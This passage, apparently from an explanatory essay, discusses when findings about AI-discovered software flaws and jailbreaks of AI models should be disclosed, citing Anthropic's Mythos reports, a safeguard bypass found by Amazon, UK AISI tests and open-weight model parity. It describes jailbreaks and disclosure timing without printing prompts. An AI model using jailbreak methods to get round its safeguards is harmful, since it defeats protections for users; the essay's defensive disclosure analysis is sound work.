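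But secrecy makes everyone else depend on people with something to gain. In April, Anthropic claimed that its model had found thousands of serious flaws, and acknowledged that some of its claims would be hard to verify. Contractors had checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89%, but Anthropic was paying them. Two months later, the company argued that the bypass Amazon had found was minor. Both claims may well be true, but both were in Anthropic's interest, since it benefits when people think its model is powerful and the jailbreaks are weak. UK AISI's tests were valuable in April because they provided evidence from someone other than Anthropic.

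Secrecy can also slow defenders. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, at first under confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew reported that partners had asked for these agreements, and that Anthropic later adapted them so that important information could reach more people. VulnCheck, a security company, expects other researchers using AI to find many of the flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue, and worries about how many of them attackers will find and exploit first. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the subject, but recent cases of rediscovery support its point.

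The arguments for secrecy and for openness are mostly about different parts of a finding. There is a strong case for withholding prompts, exploits and unpatched flaws, but a weak one for withholding success rates, baselines and the limits of a test, because these give attackers little and outsiders need them to judge whether to worry. A developer or evaluator that withholds anything in the second group should have to give a reason, such as that the model is still unreleased.

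### When can the details come out?

Publishing details is reasonable once any one of four things has happened, though each needs checking first.

The simplest condition for publication is a fix. For a software flaw, that means a patch and some time to install it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets the company shorten its usual 30-day wait if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack in progress, and extend it if the patch is unusually hard to install. A jailbreak is fixed when its success rate has fallen to the agreed level on every affected company's model.

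An expired deadline is a weaker reason to publish, because users may still be exposed. Instead of setting a deadline, OpenAI usually publishes flaws it finds in other people's software only after the vendor or maintainer has explicitly agreed, which comes close to giving them a veto. Anthropic sets a deadline but may extend it by 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress. If the deadline for a jailbreak passes without a fix, the researcher can start by publishing the full summary and the reviewers' verdict, which puts pressure on the developer without giving attackers the prompts. She should release the method only if the developer still does nothing and users or other developers need it to protect themselves.

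A technique may also already be public. The researcher should ask whether a stranger could use it from what is online now. A rumour, a screenshot or a vague description in a news story isn't enough. If working instructions are easy to find, withholding the technique protects very little, and an accurate account may help defenders. The researcher should still avoid improving on those instructions, because a version that works nine times in ten would help attackers even if one that works once in ten is already widely available.

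The last possibility is that attackers can now get the same help from open-weight models. UK AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. A researcher who withholds a method could therefore plan to rerun her tasks on the best open-weight models in about six months. If they do as well as the original model without needing a jailbreak, the particular help she found is no longer worth withholding.

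She also has to try the old technique on the developer's newest model before she publishes. If it still works there, it may unlock abilities that no free model has, even though the baseline has caught up with her original results. This test doesn't apply to an unpatched flaw in a web server, which only becomes more urgent when free models can find it.

Some findings can be published without delay. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so keeping the details private would have protected nobody.
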